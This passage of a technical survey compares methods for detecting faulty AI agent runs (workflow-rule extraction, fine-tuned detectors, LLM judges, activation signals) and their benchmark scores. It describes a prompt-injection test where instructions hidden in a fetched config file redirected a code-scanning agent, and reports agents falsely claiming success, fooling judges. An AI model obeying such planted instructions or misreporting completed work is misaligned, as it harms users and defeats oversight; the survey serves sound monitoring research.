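Even a freshly rebuilt baseline records only what usually happens, and the usual sequence can be wrong for a particular request. Suppose an invoice arrives from a printing firm, but the invoice agent looks up and pays a different firm with a similar name. The agent has made its four usual calls in the usual order, so the probability model would score the run as normal. A rare sequence can also be correct, for example when a clerk has asked for a change of bank details.

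To tell such cases apart, a detector has to compare each call with the request and the results of earlier calls. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish detectors that use explicit signals, such as step counts and repetition, from monitors that interpret a run in light of its task, expected behaviour or safety rules. Researchers have tried three main ways of checking meaning as well as order: extracting rules from past runs, training a model on faulty runs created for training, and giving a general language model the run and a written policy.

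### Recovering a workflow from past runs

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that extracts its rules from normal runs. The detector uses only the tool calls and their order, arguments and results. A gateway can record these without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

The main example is an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It first calls a tool that lists valid symptom keywords, then a tool that recommends departments for the patient's symptoms, and then one tool per department, which returns a checklist for the visit. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call those two tools in either order. With 18 departments there are 306 ordered pairs, so a detector that had to see every order beforehand would need many past runs.

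TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has had in any past run. If orthopaedics came third in one run and psychiatry third in another, both start on level 3. The algorithm then goes back through the runs looking for a tool that came before another tool with a lower level number, and moves the first tool to that lower number. It repeats this until the levels never fall from one call to the next in any past run. For the clinic, the result is:

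```
level 1   list symptom keywords
level 2   recommend departments
level 3   orthopaedics | psychiatry | ear, nose and throat | ...
```

Tools on the same level can come in any order. The detector splits each run into execution units, each with one tool from every level. The run for the patient with two complaints becomes two units, keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics and keywords → recommendation → psychiatry.

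Next, a language model reads each unit and writes a rule with preconditions and an action. One run might give "knee pain → suggest orthopaedics" and another "arm pain → suggest orthopaedics". The model merges rules from units with the same sequence of tools, here into "knee pain or arm pain → suggest orthopaedics". Its instructions are to keep conditions that appear in most of the examples and drop outliers. This keeps one unusual past run from distorting the rule, but it could also remove a rare symptom that orthopaedics should handle.

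A new run goes through two checks. The structural check splits the run into units and flags it if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, the semantic check asks a language model whether the conditions in each unit match those in the merged rule. Suppose a patient has foot pain and the agent sends them to the ear, nose and throat department. The sequence of tools is familiar, so the run passes the structural check, but foot pain doesn't resemble any symptoms that led to that department before, so the run fails the semantic check.

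The semantic check is lenient because it compares the conditions call by call and needs only one item with a similar meaning for each call. With a stricter check, the patient with two complaints would fail both rules, because each department matches only one complaint. But if the invoice agent paid a known vendor at an unknown account, the vendor alone might be enough for a match.

Splitting runs into units also loses information, as the invoice example shows. In the 1,000 past runs, `schedule_payment` came third in the 18 runs that skipped the order check. The published algorithm would therefore put it on level 3, along with `check_order` and `update_bank_details`. In the suspicious run, the agent updated the bank details and then scheduled the payment. The algorithm would split this run into one unit that ends in the update and another that ends in the payment. Both units appear in past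 runs, so the run passes the structural check.

Removing the 18 bad runs would move `schedule_payment` to level 4. The detector could then catch a payment made before the order check, but it would still miss a payment made without any order check. In the two past runs that changed bank details, the agent updated the details, checked the order, and then made the payment. Splitting these runs produces one unit with the check and another with the update, and the second is identical to the suspicious sequence. The semantic check might still flag the new account, but its rule for this unit could not require an order check. Forrest's much simpler database of call pairs caught the missing step.

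### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs contained sequences that did not occur in normal use, for example because a user had asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files. The other half used familiar sequences with the wrong meaning, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry or a supplier audit request to the equipment division. The table compares the F1 scores of five language models used alone and as part of TraceAegis.

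| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

Most of the gain comes from missing fewer anomalies. In the clinic test, DeepSeek-V3 alone missed 67 of the 300 anomalies, and TraceAegis with the same model missed 11. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis found all 150 unfamiliar sequences whichever model it used. Its semantic check depended more on the model, finding between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong meaning. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might benefit less from TraceAegis. Half of the test set was anomalous, a far higher share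 than in normal use.

The test may have been easier than it looks because the classes differ in length. In the clinic data, normal runs averaged 4.67 calls, unfamiliar sequences 3.41, and familiar but wrong sequences 6.63, so a program that only counted calls might separate many of them. For this reason, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how much a detector's score improves on a baseline that uses only run length. The TraceAegis comparison does not include such a baseline.

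Liu and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn. Without the levels and units, DeepSeek-V3's F1 in the clinic test fell from 0.965 to 0.756, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.948 to 0.499. Both models scored higher alone, so badly formed rules were worse than no rules. In one case the model combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology in a single rule and left the oncology tool out of one of its conditions.

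Removing the preconditions instead lowered F1 only to 0.908 and 0.892. Recall stayed around 0.92, which is puzzling because a purely structural check should miss the familiar sequences, and these were half of the anomalies. Either the reduced version still checked meaning in some way, or many of the "familiar" sequences contained new units.

In the last test, at a technology company, the researchers attacked an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. They hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. The instructions either made the agent write its report before verifying the findings or replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. This figure is recall, although the paper calls it accuracy, and the paper gives no matching count of false alarms on the company's normal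 runs.

### Where a fixed workflow helps and where it breaks

Like the detectors in the previous section, TraceAegis needs clean past runs and a new profile when the agent changes. New runs can add permitted relations between tools but never remove any, so if a fraudulent run is included in the profile, later normal runs cannot correct it. *Structural Baselines* reports that a reference built from successful runs also does not transfer cleanly between domains.

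The method also assumes that the agent works in a fairly fixed way, as the clinic agent does by design. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a strict rule about order on both scripted runs and an agent with more freedom. The runs took place in a simulated support desk for refund requests, and the rule required each one to follow the steps of a scripted solution. On runs generated from that script, the rule caught all 50 cases of a wrong tool call and raised no false alarms. When a language model handled the requests instead, a separate checker found no violation in 47 of its runs, but the order rule flagged 27 of them, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once or without first checking eligibility. A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged 17 of the 47.

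TraceAegis is more flexible than that rule, but with an open-ended coding agent it would probably fail in the opposite way, by permitting too much. Such an agent reads, edits and tests files in whatever order the problem requires. Given enough past runs, nearly every tool will have appeared near the start of one, so TraceAegis would place nearly all tools on the same level and its structural check would permit almost anything. Much of the work also goes through a single tool that runs shell commands. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGIL* that the same shell call can be harmless or a violation, depending on the file it targets and what the agent checked beforehand. The runs are also longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), failed runs from two benchmarks, one of them for coding, averaged 29.3 and 119.7 steps, compared with fewer than five for a normal clinic run.

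### Training on faults made to order

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to learn what faults look like in general. The researchers made faulty runs from good ones instead of collecting real failures. They took 34,436 runs from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. In each run they chose a step, preferably in the middle, and introduced an error. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from the error. Because the researchers knew which step they had changed, every faulty run was already labelled.

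For the invoice agent, the procedure might replace `check_order` with a second `lookup_vendor` and let the model continue to the payment. The label would be step 3.

The faults fall into three classes. In a *task failure*, the agent reasons wrongly or makes a bad call and does not reach its goal. In *process inefficiency*, it reaches the goal but with loops or detours. In *unwarranted continuation*, it keeps going after the task has become impossible or is already finished. The process produced 31,742 faulty runs, which were paired with their originals to form TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked 500 runs and agreed with the class in 96.2% of cases and with the step in 94.5%.

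The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, fine-tuned to output a verdict and the first faulty step. To save computing, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and trains two narrow matrices *A* and *B*:

*h* = (*W*₀ + *BA*)*x*

A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, but at rank 8, the value used here, *A* and *B* together have only 16,000. Training raises the probability of each token in the correct report.

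The table compares TrajAD with untrained models of similar size. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. The last column is the share of cases in which the model identified the exact step and described the error in words similar to the label's.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Exact step and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
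| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

The gain in detection is solid, but the gap in the last column is harder to interpret. The team added the condition on wording because models in early tests scored around 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. However, the check compares character strings, not meaning. A model trained on TrajBench has learned how its error descriptions are worded, while an untrained model may name the right step and still get no credit because of its phrasing.

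Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate errors regardless of scale, but the largest model they tried had eight billion parameters. Mohammadi used a general model with 14 billion parameters and told it to check each step. For the five types of fault that were steps the agent had taken, the model named the right step in all 209 cases it detected. His runs were short and scripted, so this result does not show that the model would do well on TrajBench, but it counts against the claim that general models fail at any scale.

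The team also left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data to test whether the training carries over to new kinds of task. Macro-F1 on those tasks barely changed, at 83.1% compared with 83.8% with full training. However, the score for exact step and error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%, so recognising that something is wrong seems to transfer better than finding where the error is.

TrajAD may have achieved both results by noticing a change in writing style, because a different model took over the writing after the error in each faulty run. The transfer test cannot rule this out, since the faulty runs in the new domain were produced the same way. Testing TrajAD on failures that agents produced by themselves would settle the question.

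When deployed, TrajAD would check the run at fixed intervals, stop the agent when it found a fault, restore the state from before the faulty step and have the agent try again. This suits a coding agent that works on a copy of the files better than an agent that makes payments.

### Giving a judge the task and the policy

The third approach needs no training. A general language model, usually called a judge, receives the run with instructions for assessing it. Mohammadi's prompt has the usual parts. It begins with the support desk's eight-point procedure, which requires, for example, that the agent confirm eligibility before moving any money. Next come the customer's request, the agent's thought, tool call and result at each step, and the final reply. The prompt also lists six types of fault and instructs the judge to go through the steps in order. The judge returns its reasoning, a verdict,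 the number of the first faulty step, the type of fault and its confidence. The reasoning comes first so that the model works through the run before giving a verdict. *MAADBench* (2026) similarly provides the full run in a structured format, along with definitions of each anomaly.

A judge catches more faulty tool calls when it sees the agent's steps and is told to check them. If the agent issues a correct refund without checking eligibility, its reply to the customer is the same as in a proper run, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect the fault. Mohammadi's judge flagged all 200 hidden faults of this kind, and none of 100 clean runs, when it saw the steps and was told to check them. In a later experiment, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was satisfactory, and it flagged 6 of the 50 runs with a wrong tool call.

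Monitors need a way to find the relevant calls in a long run. The judge in *ScopeBench* (2026) looks for agents that do more than they were authorised to do. It can list the calls, search their arguments and results, and open single steps. To report a violation, it must cite at least one call and the clause that the agent broke, and give a short reason. A reviewer can then use the citations to check the verdict without reading the whole run. Wang and colleagues describe other monitors that first extract the relevant fragments and then judge only those. This costs less, but the verdict depends on extracting the right fragments.

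Another option is to judge each call separately, but then false alarms add up. If each call has an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a clean run of *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ (*AgentPolicyForge*, 2026). With *p* at 1%, a clean run of 15 calls, about the average length in that paper's data, has a 14% chance of a false alarm. The paper's system therefore reviews each finding a second time and drops it if, for instance, the quoted rule was optional or did not apply to that agent.

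The cost and delay of a judge depend on how much it reads and writes. *MCAIR* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini used about 5,000 tokens to judge a full run, compared with 1,160 for the final answer alone. The judges it tested took one to three seconds per call on average. Mohammadi's model, on a single workstation, took 10.4 seconds to check the steps and 3.5 seconds to judge only the reply. It wrote about three times as much when checking the steps, so most of the delay probably came from writing out the reasoning. The added cost and delay hardly matter for 50 invoices a day, but with an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour, they might limit the judge to runs that a cheaper detector has already flagged.

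Rules about order don't need a judge at all if somebody can express them precisely. VIGIL uses a language model only to translate a written policy into formal conditions, which a logic solver then checks against the log. For the invoice agent, one such condition would be:

always: `schedule_payment` for invoice *x* ⇒ at some earlier point, `check_order` for invoice *x*

VIGIL catches the missing order check that TraceAegis would let through. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge on 152 real runs, 72 of which violated a policy. VIGIL found 69 violations with eight false alarms, while the judge found 48 with five false alarms. On a benchmark of prompt injections, their F1 scores were almost equal (94.2% for VIGIL and 94.1% for the judge), apparently because those violations depend less on the order of events.

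VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. The translation took 4.05 of those seconds, but a company could do it once and reuse the result. VIGIL missed a violation when a script deleted a file internally, because the log recorded only that the script had run. It also raised a false alarm over a single calendar change, because the translation had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes.

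### Data, labels and access

| | TraceAegis | TrajAD | Judge with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past runs | Many normal runs of the same agent | A large set of good runs, possibly from other agents | None |
| Labels | Assurance that the past runs were normal | Class and step of each fault, which the process supplies | None to operate, some to test it |
| Log content | Tool calls, arguments, results and order | The same, plus the agent's reasoning | The request, the policy and the steps |
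| Model | A general model to write and compare rules | A model that the team can fine-tune | A general model |
| Standard for a fault | What the agent did before | The kinds of fault in the training data | The request and the written policy |

None of the three methods would work on a log recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings. TraceAegis has the easiest data requirements to meet, since a gateway can supply everything it reads. TrajAD was trained on runs that include the agent's thoughts, which many logs lack. A judge can work without the thoughts, but if an outside company hosts it, every invoice it reads goes to that company's servers. A small fine-tuned model such as TrajAD can run in-house.

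For the invoice agent, the written policy is probably the best place to start, because the most important rule is short and a program can enforce it before the payment is sent. A judge could then catch the payment to the wrong firm by comparing the vendor on the invoice with the vendor the agent looked up.

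## How well do detectors perform on shared benchmarks?

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who tested a detector on data they had built for it. TraceAegis's F1 of 0.965 on clinic runs does not show whether it is a better detector than TrajAD, because the two were tested on different runs, with different faults and a different share of anomalies. On a shared benchmark, all detectors score the same steps and are evaluated against the same labels. *MAADBench*, from September 2026, compares 25 detectors this way.

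### Escape rooms with known answers

Labelling runs by hand is slow. Expert annotators spent 84.3 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, an earlier collection of failed multi-agent runs. The labels also become outdated, since newer models make different mistakes. MAADBench avoids these problems by building tasks from parts whose answers a program already has.

In an escape room, a team of four agents (an observer, a clue solver, an item manager and a planner) has to set instruments to the right reading. In one puzzle, the observer first has to find the real clue, which contains two short computer programs, among the notes on the floor. The clue solver works out that the first program returns 3 and that the second, given that 3, returns 16. The benchmark's rules add a million, which makes a change of 1,000,016 kelvins. The observer then has to choose the working thermometer, which reads 88°C,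 over a fake one, and the item manager adds the change to the reading. A difference of one kelvin is the same as one degree Celsius, so the answer is 1,000,104°C.

A program generated all of these values in advance, so it can compare each agent's output with the correct one and label every action without a person or another model. The hardest rooms have four puzzles that lock and unlock each other. The program checks all 24 possible orders of these puzzles, so it can also label a choice of puzzle that will later make the room unsolvable.

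The researchers created 200 rooms and ran five models in them, with and without unit-conversion tools. They tested most models at three randomness settings. The resulting 5,200 runs cost about $394 in model fees. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 completed 17%, although the average success rate for single actions was about 81%. When newer models come out, anyone can generate and label a new set at a similar cost.

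The faults are natural in that nobody inserted them, but the tasks are artificial. The agents follow a fixed sequence of roles and pass each other structured messages, and the rooms contain deliberate traps such as broken instruments.

### Errors inside solved puzzles

In MAADBench, a failed action is "silent" if the team still solves the puzzle and "loud" if it doesn't. The earlier studies used "silent" for a failed run without an error.

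Between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions were silent, depending on the model. For example, an agent might skip a conversion tool that the rules required but still do the conversion correctly. Bad choices by the planner were always silent, because the team could solve the chosen puzzle and only later find out that the choice had locked the others. Errors in the final calculation were always loud, since a wrong reading fails the puzzle.

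The invoice agent could make this kind of silent error by comparing an invoice with the wrong order when both have the same total. The right supplier would still receive the right sum, so the run would pass a check of the outcome, but the same mistake could cause a wrong outcome another time if the totals differed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, looked for such hidden faults on a larger scale. They collected 31,264 runs of an agent system called OpenClaw, using six models, on an existing set of tool-use tasks. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the task's own check, 2,904 (9.3%) contained an anomaly in the steps the agent took, such as writing data before resolving an ambiguity or continuing after an error it had seen. These labels involve more judgement than MAADBench's, but they matched human annotators' verdicts in 93.3% of a sample of 300 runs.

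### Scores by method and by labels

MAADBench compares detectors on 17,180 labelled actions from the runs with the least randomness. Of these actions, 19.68% were anomalous. It trains the detectors on a random 80% of the actions and tests them on the rest. The table gives the range of AUROC scores within each family of methods. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels available | Feature tables | Graphs | Multi-agent detectors | Gemma 4 as judge |
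|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38–0.54 | | | 0.54–0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.51–0.60 | 0.42–0.70 | 0.42 | |
| A few anomalies | 0.79–0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.57–0.63 |
| All | 0.80–0.88 | | 0.83 | |

The feature tables hold durations, token counts and an embedding of everything the agents have written so far. The graph methods represent agents as points and their messages as links. The multi-agent detectors also use such graphs, but were built to find a compromised member of a team. The judges are four open models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with up to 31 billion parameters. "A few anomalies" means 5% of the labelled anomalies, except for the judges, whose instructions included three normal and three anomalous examples instead.

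Labels matter more than the choice of method. The best detector without any labels, one of the smaller Gemma models, scored 0.596, and the best with all of them, XGBoost, scored 0.878. DeepSAD closed most of this 0.28 gap with a small share of the labels, scoring 0.803. It is similar to the sphere method described earlier but also pushes known anomalies away from the centre. In ADBench, a large comparison on ordinary tables of data, the gap between the best detectors with no labels and with all labels was about 0.20.

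An AUROC of 0.878 still leaves many false alerts. To turn scores into alerts, the researchers flagged as many actions as there were anomalies in the test set, which makes precision and recall equal. XGBoost's F1 of 0.587 therefore means that about four in ten of its alerts were false. A real operator would not know how many anomalies there were, so they could not set the threshold this way.

### Telling actions apart is not the same as telling good from bad

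These overall scores also mix seven kinds of action with very different failure rates. In the test data, 42.7% of the final calculations failed, but only 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle was solved did. A detector can therefore raise its score by flagging the kinds of action that fail most often, without recognising faults in individual actions.

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.80 without being able to tell a wrong payment from a correct one. Suppose a log has 100 payments, 40 of them wrong, and 100 invoice readings, one of them wrong, and a detector scores every payment 1 and every reading 0. AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct step in which the wrong step scores higher, with ties counted as half. The 41 wrong steps and 159 correct steps make 6,519 pairs. The detector ranks 3,960 of them correctly (wrong payments above correct readings) and 60 incorrectly, and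 the other 2,499 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore 5,209.5 / 6,519, or 0.80.

MAADBench also reports AUROC for each kind of action separately, and the order of the methods changes a good deal.

| Detector | All actions together | Average over kinds of action |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| G-Safeguard (multi-agent), all labels | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| DeepSAD, a few anomalies | 0.80 | 0.69 |
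| DOMINANT (graph), normal actions only | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B, six examples | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Within a single kind of action, DOMINANT is on average slightly worse than guessing, even though it looks like the best method that needs only normal data. The largest Gemma judge rises in this comparison to the level of a detector that had all the labels. These averages are rough because they weight every kind of action equally, even the one that almost never fails, but they greatly weaken the paper's case against judges. The stronger argument against judges is their running time, since the 31-billion-parameter judge needed 6.2 hours on a GPU, while the other detectors took between 3 and 26 minutes each.

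The planner's choices were the hardest to assess, with an average AUROC of 0.51 over all methods, but scores varied widely. XGBoost reached 0.87, while the Gemma judges without examples scored between 0.19 and 0.36, so they usually rated the bad choices as *more* normal than the good ones. A choice that leads to a dead end three moves later can look sensible when the agent makes it.

XGBoost's result may be inflated. All five models played the same 200 rooms, and the researchers split the data into training and test sets by action rather than by room. When one model's choice in a room was in the test set, another model's choice in the same room was probably in the training set, so XGBoost could have learned which choices fail in which rooms.

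### How early do detectors catch a fault?

One mistake often causes others. If the observer picks a fake clue, the solver answers the wrong problem and the item manager sets the wrong reading. In puzzles with several failed actions, the 25 methods caught an average of 29% of first errors, 47% of middle errors and 29% of last errors. XGBoost caught 38% of first errors and 67% of last errors.

This is partly because different kinds of action occur at different points in the sequence. Recall for first errors was at most 0.04 lower than for the same kinds of action failing alone. So a wrongly chosen clue is hard to detect whether or not it leads to further errors. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants to stop a payment, because the detector is more likely to flag a later step than the misreading that caused it.

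### Distance from successful runs

MAADBench's detectors examine what agents write and how long they take. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, from October 2026, tests a signal from inside the agent's own model. (The paper's other half is about naming the faulty step, which is a separate problem.)

The data come from τ-bench, a simulated service desk where an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and only 64 of its 660 runs succeeded. In most of the failed runs, the agent stopped too soon or handed the customer to a human, without doing anything irreversible.

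When a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The detector takes the final layer's list of 4,096 numbers just before the agent acts at each step. From the trusted successful runs it calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of every number in the list. The score of step *t* is then

*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − *μ*)/*σ*‖₂ / √*d*

where *h*ₜ is the step's list of activations and *d* is its length. In words, the detector measures how many standard deviations each number is from its usual value, squares these, averages them and takes the square root. With only three numbers, at 1, −2 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(9/3), or 1.73.

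A run's score is the score of its most unusual step. When the researchers scored one of the 64 trusted runs, they left it out of the reference so that it wouldn't help define what counted as normal. The table compares the signal with simpler ones on the same runs.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | 95% interval | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
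| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 | | |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judge without examples | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Cycle detection searches for repeated tool calls and for repeated content in the agent's messages. Only 27% of the failed runs contained any repeated calls, because an agent that gives up early stops before it starts repeating them. The text embedding measures how much the agent's messages differ from those in successful runs.

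The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, an open model. When asked for a failure score from 0 to 100, it answered 100 for 640 of the 660 runs. The probability it gave to a verdict of failure varied more, but ranking the runs by that probability was still no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one, and the judge had no access to the database. The test used one fairly small model with one prompt, so the result is weak evidence about judges in general.

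The internal signal works mainly for agents that run on open models, because companies that sell access to closed models generally don't give customers the activations. It takes only about a third of a millisecond per run. It also holds up better than the text embedding when the reference set of supposedly successful runs includes failed ones. In a test on a smaller set of runs, where failed runs made up 30% of the reference set, the internal signal's AUROC hardly changed (0.842 before and 0.849 after), while the text embedding's fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

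### Length as a rival explanation

A program that only counts steps reached 0.716 on these data. On the airline runs it reached 0.769, almost the same as the internal signal's 0.783. So any detector whose score rises with run length would have done well, even if it was meant to measure something else.

The internal signal probably benefits from this too, because it uses the highest score of any step, and a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. Similarly, the highest of ten throws of a die averages 5.8, while the highest of three throws of the same die averages 5.0.

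To correct for this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts each detector's score from the logarithm of the transcript's length, then ranked the runs by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. The internal signal fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing. It is still useful after the correction, but the correction uses transcript length and not the number of steps, which was the stronger of the two simple signals. The paper's planned tests do not compare the internal signal with the step count either.

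The activation signal's advantage over transcript length also varies by task. In repeat tests on seven combinations of models and arithmetic or financial questions, the activation signal beat length on four, tied on one and lost on two. With Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic, length scored 0.76 and the activation signal 0.65.

Failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones. Failed airline runs were longer because the agent kept trying before it gave up, but failed shop runs were slightly shorter. The invoice agent's failures would go both ways, since a loop makes a run longer and a missing order check makes it shorter. A fair baseline should therefore compare each run with the typical length for its task. A complicated detector is worth using only if it beats that baseline on the same runs.

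Some failures can also be detected from tool errors. Excluding every run with a tool error left 73 failures and 62 successes, drawn from this and an earlier set of runs. On these, the internal signal scored only 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720), far below 0.787. The paper calls the lower score the honest headline for failures with no surface signal.

### A different simulated customer

In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. An earlier set of runs used GPT-4o for this role, and a later set used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. With this change, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the internal signal's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The agent was the same in both sets and always chose the most probable next word.

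The text embedding covers only the agent's messages, but the customer's words can still affect it indirectly because the agent responds to them. For instance, a more talkative customer might lead the agent to write longer explanations, which could make successful and failed runs look alike.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the two sets contained only 21 and 13 successful runs, and each mixed airline and shop customers. On airline runs alone, the text embedding still reached 0.745 with the Qwen customer. The drop may therefore come partly from the shop runs, or from using one reference for both airline and shop runs.

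A detector's score on simulated conversations partly depends on which simulator wrote the other party's messages. A text detector for the invoice agent could do well on a thousand invoices and emails written by one model, then do badly when real suppliers write in their own ways. Testing the detector on messages from a second simulator would be an easy way to check for this before deployment.

### Planted and natural faults

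Many of the better scores in earlier tests, including those for Trajectory Guard and for TrajAD by Liu and colleagues, were measured on planted faults. Planting faults makes it easy to get exact labels and any number of examples. But the person or model that plants a fault also determines how obvious it is and, as with TrajAD, may leave traces that a detector can learn instead of the fault itself.

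Natural faults are the ones that matter, but somebody has to find out what went wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used the databases of existing benchmarks for this. Its main data are 9,876 public runs on a newer version of τ-bench, with eight models that include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. These agents were far better than Llama-3.1-8B and failed in only 1,730 runs. In 616 of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. This "false success", as the paper calls it, made up nearly half of the failures with airline and shop customers but only 3% with telecom customers, where a separate simulated user could check the result.

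Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, served as judges, each with five prompts. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, and adding the full task specification did not help. Confident endings seem to have swayed the judges. Runs with wording such as "successfully" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the agent had done the job.

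A much simpler classifier, which weights words and pairs of words by how distinctive they are, scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. This result is somewhat circular because Advani used phrases in the last message to decide which failures were false successes. However, hiding the 30 main trigger words from the classifier barely changed its score, and it still did well without the last message.

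The second half of the study is harder to interpret. On AppWorld, a collection of tasks with simulated personal apps, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but every run in this comparison had failed. Some agents had reported success and others had admitted failure. The judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer no for every run and score 0.5. The best judge's score is therefore no evidence against judges, and the classifier's score does not show that it can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

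Other tests of judges have gone much better:

| Test | Faults | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi's refund desk | Planted | A model with 14 billion parameters | Flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 clean runs |
| Advani's Trajectory Guard paper | Mostly planted | Several | F1 up to 0.95 |
| VIGIL's real runs | Natural | Claude Opus 4.6 | Found 48 of 72 violations, with five false alarms |
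| *OpenClawBench* | Natural | GPT-5.4 | F1 of 0.427 |
| Advani's false successes | Natural | Five models | AUROC of 0.65 at most |

Judges did better on planted faults, but the tests differ in other ways. For example, the judges on the refund desk and in the VIGIL comparison had written rules to apply. In OpenClawBench, judges without training erred mainly because their threshold for an anomaly was lower than the one used for the labels. They flagged 42 to 50% of the runs, while only 14.8% were labeled anomalous. A fine-tuned model with 12 billion parameters flagged 18.2%, caught 81% of the anomalies and had an F1 of 0.729. Unlike GPT-5.4, it had learned from thousands of examples what this benchmark counts as an anomaly, so the gap of 0.302 between the two models reflects agreement with the labels as much as skill at finding faults.

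None of these studies gives the same judge planted and natural faults from the same tasks, which would be the cleanest comparison. The named judges in the table are also all older than some agents now in use, such as Claude Opus 4.8, one of the agents in MAADBench.

### Unseen models and unseen tasks

A company may replace an agent's model several times a year, so a detector needs to work on models that were not in its training data. MAADBench reports results for each model separately. The AUROC of the largest Gemma judge varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model the agent used. Detectors trained on labeled runs varied less, but their training data included runs from all five models, so the results do not show how well they would work on a new one.

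OpenClawBench tested whether its fine-tuned detector works on a model missing from the training data. With every run by gpt-oss-20B removed from training, the detector kept its advantage on that model's runs, although the tasks still came from the same collection. Methods that use activations are harder to transfer to a new model, because each model has its own activations and often a different number of them. A new model would need a new reference, although in one small test a handful of successful runs worked nearly as well as 21.

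Testing a detector on new tasks requires a split that keeps all runs of a task in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the detector can memorise what success looks like on that task. Advani's score of 0.83 comes from such a split. MAADBench splits its data at random, so runs of the same task, and even steps of the same run, can end up in both sets.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to exclude some vendors and all runs by the newest version of the agent from the training data. The company could then compare the detector with a rule that flags any run with an unusual number of calls. The test would need real mistakes from the company's own records, even if there are only thirty.

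## How many alerts are false in real use?

A detector can do well on a company's own past mistakes and still produce mostly false alerts in daily use. Researchers fill their test sets with faulty runs so that there are enough to count, but in live traffic perhaps only one run in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, is faulty.

### From test scores to precision

Precision in live use depends on the detector's recall *r*, its false positive rate *f* and the base rate π. Real cases that the detector flags make up a share π*r* of all runs, and normal runs that it flags make up a share (1 − π)*f*. Therefore

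precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

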